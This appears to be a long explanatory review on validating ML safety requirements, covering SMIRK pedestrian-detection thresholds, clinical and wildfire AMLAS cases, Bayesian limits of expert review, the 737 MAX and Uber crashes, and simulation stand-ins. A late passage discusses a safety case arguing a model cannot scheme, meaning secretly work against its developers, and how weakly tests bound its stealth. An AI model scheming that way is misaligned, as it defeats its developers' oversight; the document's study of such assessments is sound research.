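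The component missed the boy mostly at distances beyond 80 metres. Nearly all its misses of the construction worker were within 50 metres, because that is where the safety cage rejected correct detections. The simulator ran the same set of movements for every figure, so each figure should account for about 29,000 of the 87,012 pedestrian images within 50 metres. On that estimate, the component missed the construction worker in about 9% of that figure's images at that range, above the 7% limit.

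Borg and colleagues report a combined miss rate of 3.2% for all three figures at this distance, and conclude that the component meets every requirement. They examined the boy separately as the most difficult case, but not the construction worker. The safety cage was trained on three figures in casual or business clothes, and the worker's clothing may have been too different from theirs.

The consequences for braking are less clear. Once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, so wrongly rejecting a person once could prevent the car from braking for them. But the car braked in time in all four system tests that used the construction worker.

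The reviewers were right to ask about appearance, but the requirement they added has no number and doesn't specify whether the 7% limit applies to each kind of pedestrian or only to the average. A requirement to "miss no more than 7% of images of any one figure within 50 metres" would have led to a failed test and a decision about the safety cage. Even then, the simulator's eight figures would leave out many people a road-safety expert might mention, such as someone in a wheelchair or under an umbrella.

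### The 93% accuracy threshold

Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an AMLAS example that illustrates how to write a requirement. The example includes no calculation for a braking system, and the figure was not chosen for country roads at 70 km/h. In the later version of the paper, Borg and colleagues add that they validated the threshold empirically, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests.

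The system tests can't show that 93% is enough, because the detector did much better than that. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, it found the person in the first image after the four-second limit. The car avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead, and the car braked but could not stop in time. These results are evidence that the tested version is safe, but a later version could detect far fewer pedestrians and still meet the requirement. To test the threshold, the team could delete 7% of the detections and run the scenarios again.

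The team should try both scattered and consecutive deletions. At ten images a second, an isolated miss delays braking by only 0.1 seconds, or about 2 metres at 70 km/h, but a long run of misses could prevent the car from braking at all.

The accuracy metric is also flawed because the testers divided the number of correctly detected pedestrians by the total number of images, including those without a pedestrian. Within 80 metres, the detector without its safety cage found 151,976 pedestrians in 158,066 images, which gives 96.1%. But 5,880 of the images contained no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. If more than 7% of the images had been empty, a perfect detector would have failed.

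The detector found the pedestrian in 99.9% of the images that contained one. A reviewer could have discovered the difference by asking what score a perfect model would get. Borg and colleagues report that their team spent a lot of time agreeing on how to count detections, and they recommend internal training on the subject. Reviewers need the same training before they judge a threshold.

By contrast, the four-second limit also came from earlier work, but Borg and colleagues checked it against the system's behaviour by calculating braking distances at different speeds. A reader can repeat part of the check. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the requirement to identify pedestrians within 80 metres.

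### The five-frame requirement

The limit on flickering is stricter than one would expect from the other limits. A five-frame sequence is acceptable if the detector misses the pedestrian in at most one frame. If the miss rate is *p* and misses are independent, the share of acceptable sequences is (1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴. The first term is the chance of no misses, and the second is the chance of exactly one.

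At a miss rate of 7%, the two terms are 69.6% and 26.2%, so about 95.8% of sequences are acceptable. The requirement is 99%, which needs a miss rate of no more than about 3.3%. A developer who aimed for the 7% limit would therefore fail the five-frame requirement. A good enough detector can meet both requirements, so they don't contradict each other, but the inspectors could have asked why one limit allows about twice as many misses as the other.

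Consecutive misses make the requirement harder to meet. With its safety cage, the component missed 2,972 of the 152,186 pedestrian images within 80 metres, or 2.0%. If misses at that rate were independent, about 0.4% of sequences would be unacceptable. The testers found that 2.3% were unacceptable, about six times as many, so the misses clearly cluster.

That result also fails the requirement as written, which is that 99% of sequences must be acceptable, so at most 1% can be unacceptable. In their results, Borg and colleagues use a limit of 3% instead and conclude that the component passes. One of the two figures may be a misprint. If the 99% is correct, the complete component fails, although the detector without its safety cage passes, with 0.13% of sequences unacceptable.

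The final tests came after the requirements were reviewed, so the reviewers could not have known this result. But it shows why someone should compare the limits in the test report with the version of the requirements that the reviewers approved, since Sn2.2 can support only the 99% figure that the inspectors read.

### Other gaps in the SMIRK requirements

The robustness requirements, including the two that the inspectors added, apply only within 50 metres. At 70 km/h, the decision to brake begins at 78 metres. No requirement therefore specifically covers children or unusual clothing for the first 28 metres of the approach, although the general accuracy requirement still applies.

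Another gap concerns people who are not upright. Borg and colleagues explain that SMIRK isn't meant to detect someone sitting or lying on the road, but their summary of the operating conditions covers any stationary pedestrian, which would include a fallen cyclist or a collapsed walker. The project should either exclude these people from the operating conditions and give a reason, or return the problem to system safety so that another part of the car can protect them.

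The requirement to reject objects that don't resemble the training data has a similar problem. As written, it has no exception for close objects, but the team switched off the safety cage for objects less than 10 metres away after finding it unreliable at close range.

In the final tests, the complete component also missed 22% of pedestrians who were entering or leaving the camera's view. They appeared in only 1,031 of more than 200,000 images, so they hardly affected the average. But someone who has just come into view from the side may be about to step in front of the car. A driver-safety engineer could judge whether this group needs its own limit, or whether the next few images would show the person clearly and soon enough.

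### Clinicians as sources of hazards and requirements

In the best-documented medical example, clinical opinion changed the model itself. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined AI Clinician, which recommends sepsis treatment. They used clinical experts' views and published research to define four hazards in this treatment, then described situations in which a particular decision would be unsafe.

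The researchers used these descriptions to count unsafe decisions in the records of past intensive-care patients. AI Clinician recommended fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors had made in three of the four situations, and the fourth showed no statistically significant difference. The researchers then changed the training reward to discourage unsafe recommendations. The retrained model was safer by their measure and performed as well as before.

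Asking experts to describe unsafe decisions precisely has an advantage over asking them to approve a finished list, because other people can then test any version of the model against the descriptions. The weakness is again that patients' records are missing information. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the human decisions they counted as hazardous, in which case the comparison makes the doctors look worse than they were.

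The University of York's guidance on an autonomous infusion pump is for an earlier stage of design. It recommends interviews or simulations with the people who will use the pump, which could lead to requirements such as training so that staff don't rely too much on the AI, a manual override so that they stay in charge, and a gradual introduction that begins in low-risk areas. These examples illustrate the method and don't come from a particular panel, so they can't show how many clinicians a team needs or how often clinicians would change a design.

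These examples all concern the people around the pump, which is where users' knowledge is most valuable, but each example still needs a measurable limit. For example, two nurses might disagree about how many alerts are overwhelming. A team could simulate shifts with two, five and ten alerts an hour and record when nurses begin to dismiss alerts without reading them. This would give the team evidence for a limit as well as the nurses' opinions.

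Laher and colleagues asked two healthcare manufacturers to judge AMLAS. They held three one-hour workshops with each company and asked about every stage of the method. The participants didn't review a set of ML safety requirements, and the paper reports no change to either product. Its main result was a recommendation for more guidance on healthcare. The researchers would prefer clinicians to take part throughout but recognise that their time is hard to get, so they suggest involving clinicians at selected points or creating dedicated roles.

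The manufacturers' answers show why those points should include the choice of metrics. A more accurate model isn't always safer, although the maker of the mammogram reader said it was, and that this made better performance difficult to separate from better safety. Suppose a model finds 810 of 900 common cancers and 80 of 100 rare ones, and an updated version finds 855 of the common cancers but only 40 of the rare ones. The overall detection rate rises from 89% to 89.5%, but the updated version misses 40 more rare cancers. A radiologist or oncologist can say whether those cancers are particularly dangerous to miss.

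The workshops are limited evidence about AMLAS. Only two manufacturers took part, and three of the paper's six authors worked for health-technology companies. The York programme that developed AMLAS also funded the project. The authors had good access to people who build these systems but were not independent judges of the method.

### Satellite detection of wildfires

York researchers have also applied AMLAS to a satellite system that detects wildfires, in the ACTIONS project. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for an ML Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection and Alert System* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2022) considers two hazards, failing to detect a fire and reporting a fire in the wrong place.

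The second hazard shows what a fire expert can add to an ML engineer's judgement. A position error of 500 metres may not matter on an open plain, where a crew can see the smoke, but in mountains it could send the crew into the next valley. The acceptable error depends on the terrain and on how crews use the alert, and an average error over all fires would not reflect this.

### General-purpose AI models

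AMLAS is mainly for conventional trained models and doesn't transfer directly to general-purpose ones such as large language models. Such models have no single defined task or operating environment, so developers can't begin with a requirement like detecting a pedestrian at 50 metres. They usually begin instead with a threat model, a description of how someone could use the AI to cause serious harm.

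Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out such an argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Its top claim is that a model doesn't have capabilities that create unacceptable risks of cyberattack. The developer identifies ways the model could contribute to an attack, chooses test tasks that represent them, and measures how well the model performs on them.

Turning a threat into a test task resembles translating an allocated requirement into an ML safety requirement, and it can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the threat is that an inexperienced criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, and the test is whether the model can break into a practice network. If the model fails, the developer might conclude that the threat is low. A security specialist could object that the test measures the wrong step, because criminals can buy stolen passwords and don't need help breaking in.

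Specialists also contribute to decisions about capability thresholds. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains why Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. Its evidence included tests by outside experts.

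*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes replacing the human panel with language models for part of this work. It applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument about cyber misuse, and the models use a Delphi process to estimate how likely individual claims are to be true. This is cheap, and other people can repeat it and read the reasons behind each estimate. But copies of one model, like reviewers who trained together, are likely to overlook the same things, so a safety case that uses such a panel should state which models took part.

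## How much confidence a favourable review justifies

A favourable review should increase a reader's confidence in the requirements by an amount that depends on how likely the panel was to notice a serious gap. Approval from a panel that approves everything is not evidence that the requirements are valid and complete. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, can be used to calculate the increase.

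### A clean review as evidence

Imagine 100 sets of ML safety requirements, 30 of which contain a serious gap. A panel reviews each set and, when there is a serious gap, has a 60% chance of noticing it.

1. The panel finds the gap in 18 of the 30 faulty sets and misses it in the other 12.
2. The remaining 70 sets have no serious gap, so they all receive a clean review.
3. That makes 82 clean reviews, and 12 of them, or about 15%, are of requirements with a serious gap.

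A clean review therefore lowers the chance of a gap from 30% to about 15%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a gap before the review and *d* is the chance the panel would catch it, the chance of a gap after a clean review is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).

| Chance of a gap before the review | Panel catches 20% | Panel catches 40% | Panel catches 60% | Panel catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 2% |
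| 30% | 26% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | 47% | 38% | 23% |

The calculation assumes that the panel never reports a serious gap that isn't there. If it wrongly objected to 14 of the 70 sound sets, only 68 sets would receive a clean review, and 12 of those, or 18%, would have a gap.

A safety case that reports only the final confidence can also overstate how much the review contributed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes several measures of how much a piece of evidence contributes. The simplest is the confidence after the evidence minus the confidence before it. In the example, confidence that there is no serious gap rises from 70% to 85%, a gain of 15 percentage points. If the team had started at 95%, the same clean review would have raised its confidence to 98%, a gain of only three points.

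### What a second panel adds

Suppose a second panel reviews the 82 sets that the first one passed, 12 of which still have a gap. If the second panel is fully independent, it catches 60% of those gaps, or about seven. About five then remain among the 75 sets that passed both reviews, so the chance of a gap falls to about 6%. If the second panel has much the same background as the first, and catches only 20% of what the first missed, it finds about two. The safety case would still contain two clean reviews, but the chance of a gap would be about 12%.

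Panels can overlap like this even if their members have never met or trained together. Suppose 15 of the 30 gaps are obvious and any panel has a 90% chance of catching each one, while the other 15 are subtle and the chance is 30%. The average is still 60%, and the first panel still misses 12, but on average 10.5 of those are subtle. A second panel of equal ability therefore catches only 4.5 of the 12, and the chance of a gap after two clean reviews is about 10% instead of 6%.

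*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* gives a formula, taken from the Assurance 2.0 method, for how much a second piece of evidence adds. It adds most when, given the first piece, it would be surprising if the claim were false but not if the claim were true. In the example, after one clean review, the chance that the second will also be clean is 91% if the panels are independent and 97% if they overlap heavily. A second clean review is likely either way, so it can't change the conclusion very much.

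A team can estimate how much the errors missed by two review panels overlap by giving both panels the same planted errors. If the first panel misses four of ten and the second finds one of those four, the team has a reason not to treat the panels as independent, though four errors are too few to estimate the overlap precisely.

### Where the inputs come from

Teams rarely know any of these inputs. To justify the 30%, a company would need records of how many of its earlier requirements had serious gaps, and those records would omit any gaps nobody has discovered. The 60% is also optimistic compared with the Lucent experiments, in which the better-performing professional teams found 38% of known faults. At that rate, a clean review would lower a 30% chance of a gap only to 21%.

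When the inputs are this uncertain, the result is better given as a range than as a single figure. If the chance of a gap before the review could be from 10% to 60%, and the panel might catch from 20% to 60% of gaps, the chance of a gap after a clean review is between 4% and 55%. That range is too wide to support a decision. The team could narrow it by planting errors to estimate what share of gaps the panel catches, and by using the history of similar projects to estimate the chance of a gap before the review.

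The usual alternative is to leave the figures unstated. Littlewood and Wright, in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, observe that people often assess critical systems rather informally, combining test results, experience of earlier systems and expert judgement in their heads. Such an assessment still depends on the same uncertain inputs, but nobody else can challenge them.

### When experts are good judges of risk

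If there are no records, someone will probably ask experts to supply the missing probabilities. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research from several fields to find out when such judgements deserve special weight. They point out that "expert" can mean either a person whose opinion others trust because of qualifications and experience, or a person whose forecasts turn out to be accurate. Safety assessors usually choose experts in the first sense and then rely on them as if they were experts in the second.

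Rae and Alexander consider three ways in which an expert might forecast better than other people:

- **Private information.** The expert might know about past events that others don't. This helps little with major accidents, because there have been too few similar ones to learn from.
- **Understanding of causes.** A structural engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold a lorry. Rae and Alexander find it plausible that experts have an advantage here, but only for causes that are local and well understood.
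- **General forecasting skill.** Some people do predict political events unusually well, but only a record of past predictions can identify them, and rare accidents don't provide one.

Experience alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. In one experiment, insurance underwriters estimated death rates only slightly better than lay people did, even though they dealt with the subject at work. When predicting the future, experts tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

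Lack of feedback is part of the explanation. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it can be trusted when the environment is regular enough that the same signs keep leading to the same outcomes, and when the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A driver learning how hard to brake on a wet road meets both conditions, but an engineer who approves a safety requirement may never find out whether it was adequate.

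Asking several experts helps if their errors differ in direction. Suppose three experts estimate that 20%, 30% and 70% of pedestrians on a road cross away from the marked crossing, and the true figure is 35%. Their errors average 18 percentage points, but the average of their estimates, 40%, is off by five points. If the true figure is 80%, all three estimates are too low, and their average is off by 40 points, the same as the experts' average error. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated ways of combining opinions forecast risk better than simple averaging. They warn that such methods make an estimate look more reliable without making it more accurate.

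Their argument was about estimating accident risk, which is a different task from reading requirements to find omissions. Many of the studies they reviewed also didn't measure how accurate anyone's estimates were, so experts may have an advantage that nobody has demonstrated.

### Failures that domain experts have never seen

Both conditions for trusting intuition are hard to meet when an ML model is involved. A driver-safety engineer may have studied hundreds of collisions, but people caused most of them, and people tend to make mistakes in fog, at night or when tired. An object detector can fail in broad daylight because of a mural or an unusual jacket, so the engineer's sense of which scenes are difficult for human drivers may not apply to it.

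The environment may not stay regular either. The model's weaknesses can change each time developers retrain it, so an expert who has learned to anticipate one version's mistakes may be wrong about the next. Feedback is also slow. A radiologist who reviews requirements for a cancer detector might learn years later that the model has been missing a particular type of tumour, if the hospital traces the missed cases at all.

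A panel's judgements differ in value even within one review. A clinician's explanation of what doubling a drug dose does to a patient deserves weight because the cause is well understood. But the same clinician's opinion that the model is unlikely to recommend a double dose deserves very little, unless the clinician has observed this model or similar ones in use.

The team can test whether reviewers can predict a model's failures. It could show each reviewer 20 recorded scenes, ten of which the detector got wrong, and ask them to guess whether the detector was right in each. Someone who guessed at random would be right about ten times, and would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Going through the answers afterwards would give reviewers some of the feedback they lack. Rae and Alexander report that practice tasks with feedback can correct systematic errors in people's estimates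 and reduce overconfidence.

### Why judgement cannot support very low failure rates

The targets for whole systems are often far outside anyone's experience. A rate of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour means one in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years. An engineer who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years accumulates 80,000 hours. If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁸ an hour, the engineer has a 99.9% chance of never seeing such a failure. If the rate is 100 times higher, the chance is still 92%. Never having seen a failure therefore barely helps the engineer tell an acceptable system from one that is 100 times too dangerous.

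Testing doesn't solve the problem either. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, testers would need about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take 34 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini examined the available methods, including testing, statistical models of how reliability improves as developers remove faults, and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that each method can demonstrate reliability only up to a limit, and that combining them raises the limit, but not far enough for complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate such high reliability.

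Doubt about the requirements adds to the expected failure rate. In the worked example, a 6% chance of a serious gap remains after two clean, independent reviews. Suppose such a gap would cause a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours. It then adds 0.06 × 10⁻⁴, or 6 × 10⁻⁶, failures per hour to the expected rate, which is 600 times the target of 10⁻⁸ even if everything else in the system is perfect. To meet the target, the team would need to believe that the chance of such a gap was below 1 in 10,000, and no review comes close to justifying that belief.

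Engineers usually derive very low failure probabilities by multiplying larger ones. If a camera channel and a radar channel each fail in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁸. But if even 1% of the camera's failures have a cause that also disables the radar, the probability is about 10⁻⁶. Domain experts can name possible shared causes, such as wet snow covering both sensors, but they can't tell by intuition whether those causes account for 1% of failures or 0.01%.

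When experts approve a failure rate like 10⁻⁸, Rae and Alexander regard this as an endorsement of the design and the way the team developed it, not an estimate of the remaining risk. The panel's verdict should therefore say that it checked the derivation and found no error, rather than that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸, which it cannot know.

Treating a target as an achievement is an old habit. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s Littlewood questioned the sales claim that Airbus's computer-based flight controls had a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight, asking how a requirement had become a fact. Strigini recommends writing out the full probabilistic argument behind such a claim. This can show that the claim is outlandish, or lead to a more modest claim and identify the evidence it needs.

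### The Boeing 737 MAX

Accident investigations sometimes reveal what experts had assessed beforehand. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The aircraft did not use machine learning, but its designers, like those of many ML systems, relied on assumptions about how people would respond to an automatic function.

The function, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and pilots assessed the hazard in a simulator. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists the assumptions behind this classification, including that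 pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to reduce the force on the controls, and follow the procedure they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

In the simulator, the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the force on the control column increase, but the tests did not include the sensor fault that could cause these effects. In both accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, as well as alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses.

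A second part of the record concerns a warning from an expert. CBS News describes a later report on the aircraft's development, according to which Boeing had assumed that a pilot could respond in about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic". Six internal documents mentioned the result over several years, but Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers. (AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed time as three seconds.)

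Qualified people can approve a false assumption because the test leaves out the conditions that make it false, and an organisation can fail to act even when one of them notices the problem. One precaution in a review of ML requirements is to present reviewers with the whole situation a user would face, including everything else that goes wrong at the same time. If a clinician is supposed to catch a model's errors, the simulated shift should include the ringing phone and the other alarms.

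The record does not show that the simulator pilots were incompetent, or that a panel reading the documents would have done better. The crashes also had many causes. Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the first crash alone. Two accidents also cannot indicate how often expert assessments fail, because nobody investigates the flights on which the assumptions held.

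### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing.

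The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system did not assign an explicit goal of crossing the road to people who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. By the time it detected an emergency, the impact was 1.2 seconds away. At the system's maximum braking of 7 m/s², the car needed about 27 metres to stop but had only about 22. The system then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

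Uber staff knew that pedestrians crossed this road away from crosswalks. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported that they occasionally met such pedestrians and had been trained to expect them. A reviewer who asked an operator what people do on this road could have found the gap in a few minutes. This is good evidence for including people who work in the setting, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, because anyone who knows about the crash will name jaywalking first. A fair test would give the original design to operators who had never heard of the crash and count how many noticed the gap.

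None of the NTSB's findings concerns an expert panel that reviewed the requirements, so the crash can't count as a failure of expert review. A better requirement also might not have prevented the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian's actions and weak state oversight as contributing factors.

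### The case for relying on experts anyway

The objections to expert judgement are not decisive, because safety cases cannot do without it. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that much of the uncertainty in a safety case comes from incomplete knowledge, so a continuing role for expert judgement seems inevitable. Even a team that relies on test results needs someone to judge whether the test roads resemble the real ones.

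Experts can also identify cases missing from a test set. If a test set has no pedestrians away from crosswalks, one operator's remark can reveal the omission. The operator doesn't need to be good at estimating probabilities, because the team can check the remark by observing the road.

A finding is much stronger evidence than an approval, because other people can check a finding, whereas the value of an approval depends on how likely the panel was to notice any gaps. A review can still be well worth doing even if a clean result proves little. In the example of 100 sets of requirements, the panel found serious gaps in 18 of them. Correcting those would reduce the number of faulty sets from 30 to 12, a large improvement in safety, but a reader of any one clean review should still assume a 15% chance of a serious gap.

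Rae and Alexander object to treating experts as instruments for measuring risk, but they still want decision-makers to listen to experts. They advise giving weight to agreement about causes and treating disagreement as a sign that the problem is poorly understood.

### Assessing confidence in AI safety cases

Researchers working on general-purpose AI models have recently tried to measure confidence in a whole safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) divides the methods into qualitative ones, which typically rely on expert judgement and a search for defeaters, and quantitative ones, which produce a number.

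*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried the quantitative approach on a small part of an argument about cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to hold, so the researchers needed about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. They used two formulas, which gave almost the same answer. One multiplies the probabilities together, assuming they are independent. The other adds up the doubts, so seven doubts of 0.7% make about 5%.

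If the team is 95% confident in each of the five claims that supported the stop-sign requirements, the same arithmetic puts its confidence in all five at 77% by multiplication and at least 75% by adding the doubts. If a clean review leaves a 15% chance of a gap in the operating conditions, confidence in the whole argument can't exceed 85%, however good the other evidence is. The researchers doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for claims about future events. They still recommend the exercise for the most capable models because it makes developers examine each part of the argument.

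The researchers propose getting the individual probabilities from a Delphi panel of language models, which consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini in 40 professional roles. The panel answered in up to five rounds and stopped early if the estimates came close together. The researchers tested it on 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, and reported better calibration than an online community of human forecasters. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because a forecaster who answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated if half the events happen. The panel's final average also gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed least between rounds, whether or not they had good reason to keep those answers.

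Human panels can be large too. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts which AI risks deserve priority. That is a different question from whether a particular safety case is sound.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. It reports that the test tasks gave "only weak confirmation" of the stronger claims, such as the claim that the model was less stealthy in real use than the most capable humans. A model's failure at test tasks is weak evidence about what it could do elsewhere. Similarly, if an expert panel finds no gap in a set of safety requirements, that is only weak evidence that the requirements are complete.

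*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that DeepMind had not analysed how much confidence each claim needed. The reviewers did not try to calculate an overall figure, because a number is most useful once the logic is sound and the team has dealt with the defeaters, and neither was true here. They recommend asking developers how confident they are in the top claim, or at least which parts of the case they consider weakest. Ideally, reviewers should form their own view of the weakest parts before they read the developer's answer. A panel for ML requirements could do the same if the moderator handed out the requirement writers' list of doubts only after collecting the panellists' individual notes.

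## Adding other evidence and deciding when to review again

An expert panel's approval is weak evidence that the requirements have no gaps. A team can strengthen the case by adding evidence that is prone to different errors than the panel's judgment. For example, simulation results can be misleading if the simulator is unrealistic, but they aren't affected by panel members deferring to a senior colleague who spoke first.

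| What experts find difficult | Evidence that can help | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a threshold is strict enough | Simulating a component that only just meets it | The simulated car and road may not behave like real ones |
| Knowing how well people see and react | Measuring people at the task | Human performance may not be safe enough |
| Remembering every combination of conditions | Listing combinations systematically | The list omits factors that nobody has named |
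| Predicting how the model will fail | Tests of the model and records from use | Serious incidents are rare |
| Checking thousands of links between documents | A language model that flags possible errors | Often nobody has measured how many errors it misses |

### Simulating a component that only just meets the requirements

Hawkins and colleagues name simulation as the other common way to validate requirements. If the team tests its real model in simulation, as SMIRK's developers did, the system may do well only because the model far exceeds the requirements.

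To test the requirements, the team needs a stand-in, a small program that takes the true positions of the simulated pedestrians, adds errors and passes the result to the braking software. It should add as many errors as the requirements allow. For the crossing detector, the team could proceed as follows.

1. Give the braking software the true positions. If the car hits someone, the detection threshold isn't the cause. In their 2020 simulations, Piazzoni and colleagues found that the car could not deal safely with a pedestrian standing in the road even when the position errors were tiny or absent, so they blamed the driving software.
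2. Add random errors up to each limit, such as missing 7% of pedestrians.
3. Group the same number of errors together in time.
4. Concentrate the errors on one kind of person. If 7% of pedestrians are children, a stand-in that misses every child and nobody else still finds 93% of pedestrians.
5. If collisions are too frequent, tighten the requirement and repeat.

If 300 runs produce no collisions, the team can be 95% confident that the collision rate in that scenario is below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 collision-free runs.

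A stand-in can also reveal that a requirement is missing. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted stand-ins to the output of real perception software on 1,000 recorded driving scenes. The three stand-ins represented a car with only a front camera, a car with only lidar (a laser scanner), and a car with both plus radar. They ran each one 500 times in a scenario where a pedestrian steps into the road. The camera-only car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, and the other two never did. The camera-only stand-in detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but reported the wrong position for the pedestrian, so a requirement on detection rate alone would not have prevented these near-collisions.

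### Why random errors are not enough

In the system described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, 14 consecutive misses can cause a crash. Suppose each approach lasts 50 frames and two stand-ins each miss 7% of frames. The first misses frames at random. After the second misses a frame, it has a 90% chance of missing the next one, so its runs of misses last ten frames on average.

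For the first stand-in, the chance that 14 particular frames in a row are all misses is 0.07¹⁴, or less than 1 in a thousand trillion. The team could simulate a million approaches without seeing such a run. For the second stand-in, the chance is 0.07 × 0.9¹³, or about 1.8%. Because a run could start at many points in the approach, about 80 of every 1,000 simulated approaches would contain one that long.

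A team that injected only random misses would conclude that a 7% miss rate was safe. A limit on consecutive misses would directly address the danger from clustered misses. If the permitted rate were lowered to 1% instead, the same clustering would still produce about 12 dangerous approaches in 1,000.

### How far to trust the simulator

A stand-in doesn't process images, so the simulated pedestrians don't need to look real, but the brakes, the road surface and the way people move still need to be realistic. If the simulated car brakes at 7 m/s² but the real one manages only 5 m/s² on a wet road, the simulated car needs 14 metres to brake to a stop from 50 km/h and the real one needs 19. A threshold that looks safe in the simulator could then be too lenient.

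Piazzoni and colleagues consider a stand-in for a vehicle's sensors and software valid only if the vehicle behaves as it would with the real ones. Checking this properly requires physical tests. Comparing the size and pattern of the errors is easier, but they consider it less effective.

There is also no widely applicable measure of validity with a threshold that a simulation must reach, according to *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022). Teams therefore tend to compare a few simulated results with real ones. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes two real drives towards a stop sign, at 10 and 25 mph, with a person partly blocking the view. Detection came late or failed, as in some of the simulations, and the researchers took this as confirmation that their simulated findings reflect reality. Because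 both drives tested the same kind of obstruction, they reasonably support the findings about obstructions but not those about fog.

### Simulating the real model to find missing conditions

Putting the real model in the simulator is still useful for finding conditions that the requirements omit. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) did this with a car that brakes for pedestrians. They wrote a formal description of the possible scenarios, and a search program combined elements of that description to find cases where the car failed to brake properly.

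The original requirement was that the detector should always detect pedestrians, assuming they were visible. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking, and fog made its performance worse. Bennaceur and colleagues treated these as separate problems. Fog cast doubt on the assumption that pedestrians were visible, but a child in clear weather was visible, so the detector should have recognised them.

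Retraining the detector on 1,000 labelled examples of children reduced the collision rate in the failed scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather. Without retraining, a rule that made the car brake gently at 30% confidence reduced collisions with children to two in 25 runs. These samples are small, and the fog experiment had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. Even five successes in five runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

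Bennaceur and colleagues' search covers only the features in the scenario description, so they don't claim it is complete. Domain experts can extend that description. For example, if a test driver mentions children who run, the team can add running to it and search again.

### Measuring what people can do

Experts may suggest that a model should be as good as a person without knowing how good people are. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) measured how well people recognise cars in photographs altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes in brightness. For each alteration, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images. About 2,000 people recruited online took part, and five of them judged each image as "car" or "not car" after seeing it for a fifth of a second.

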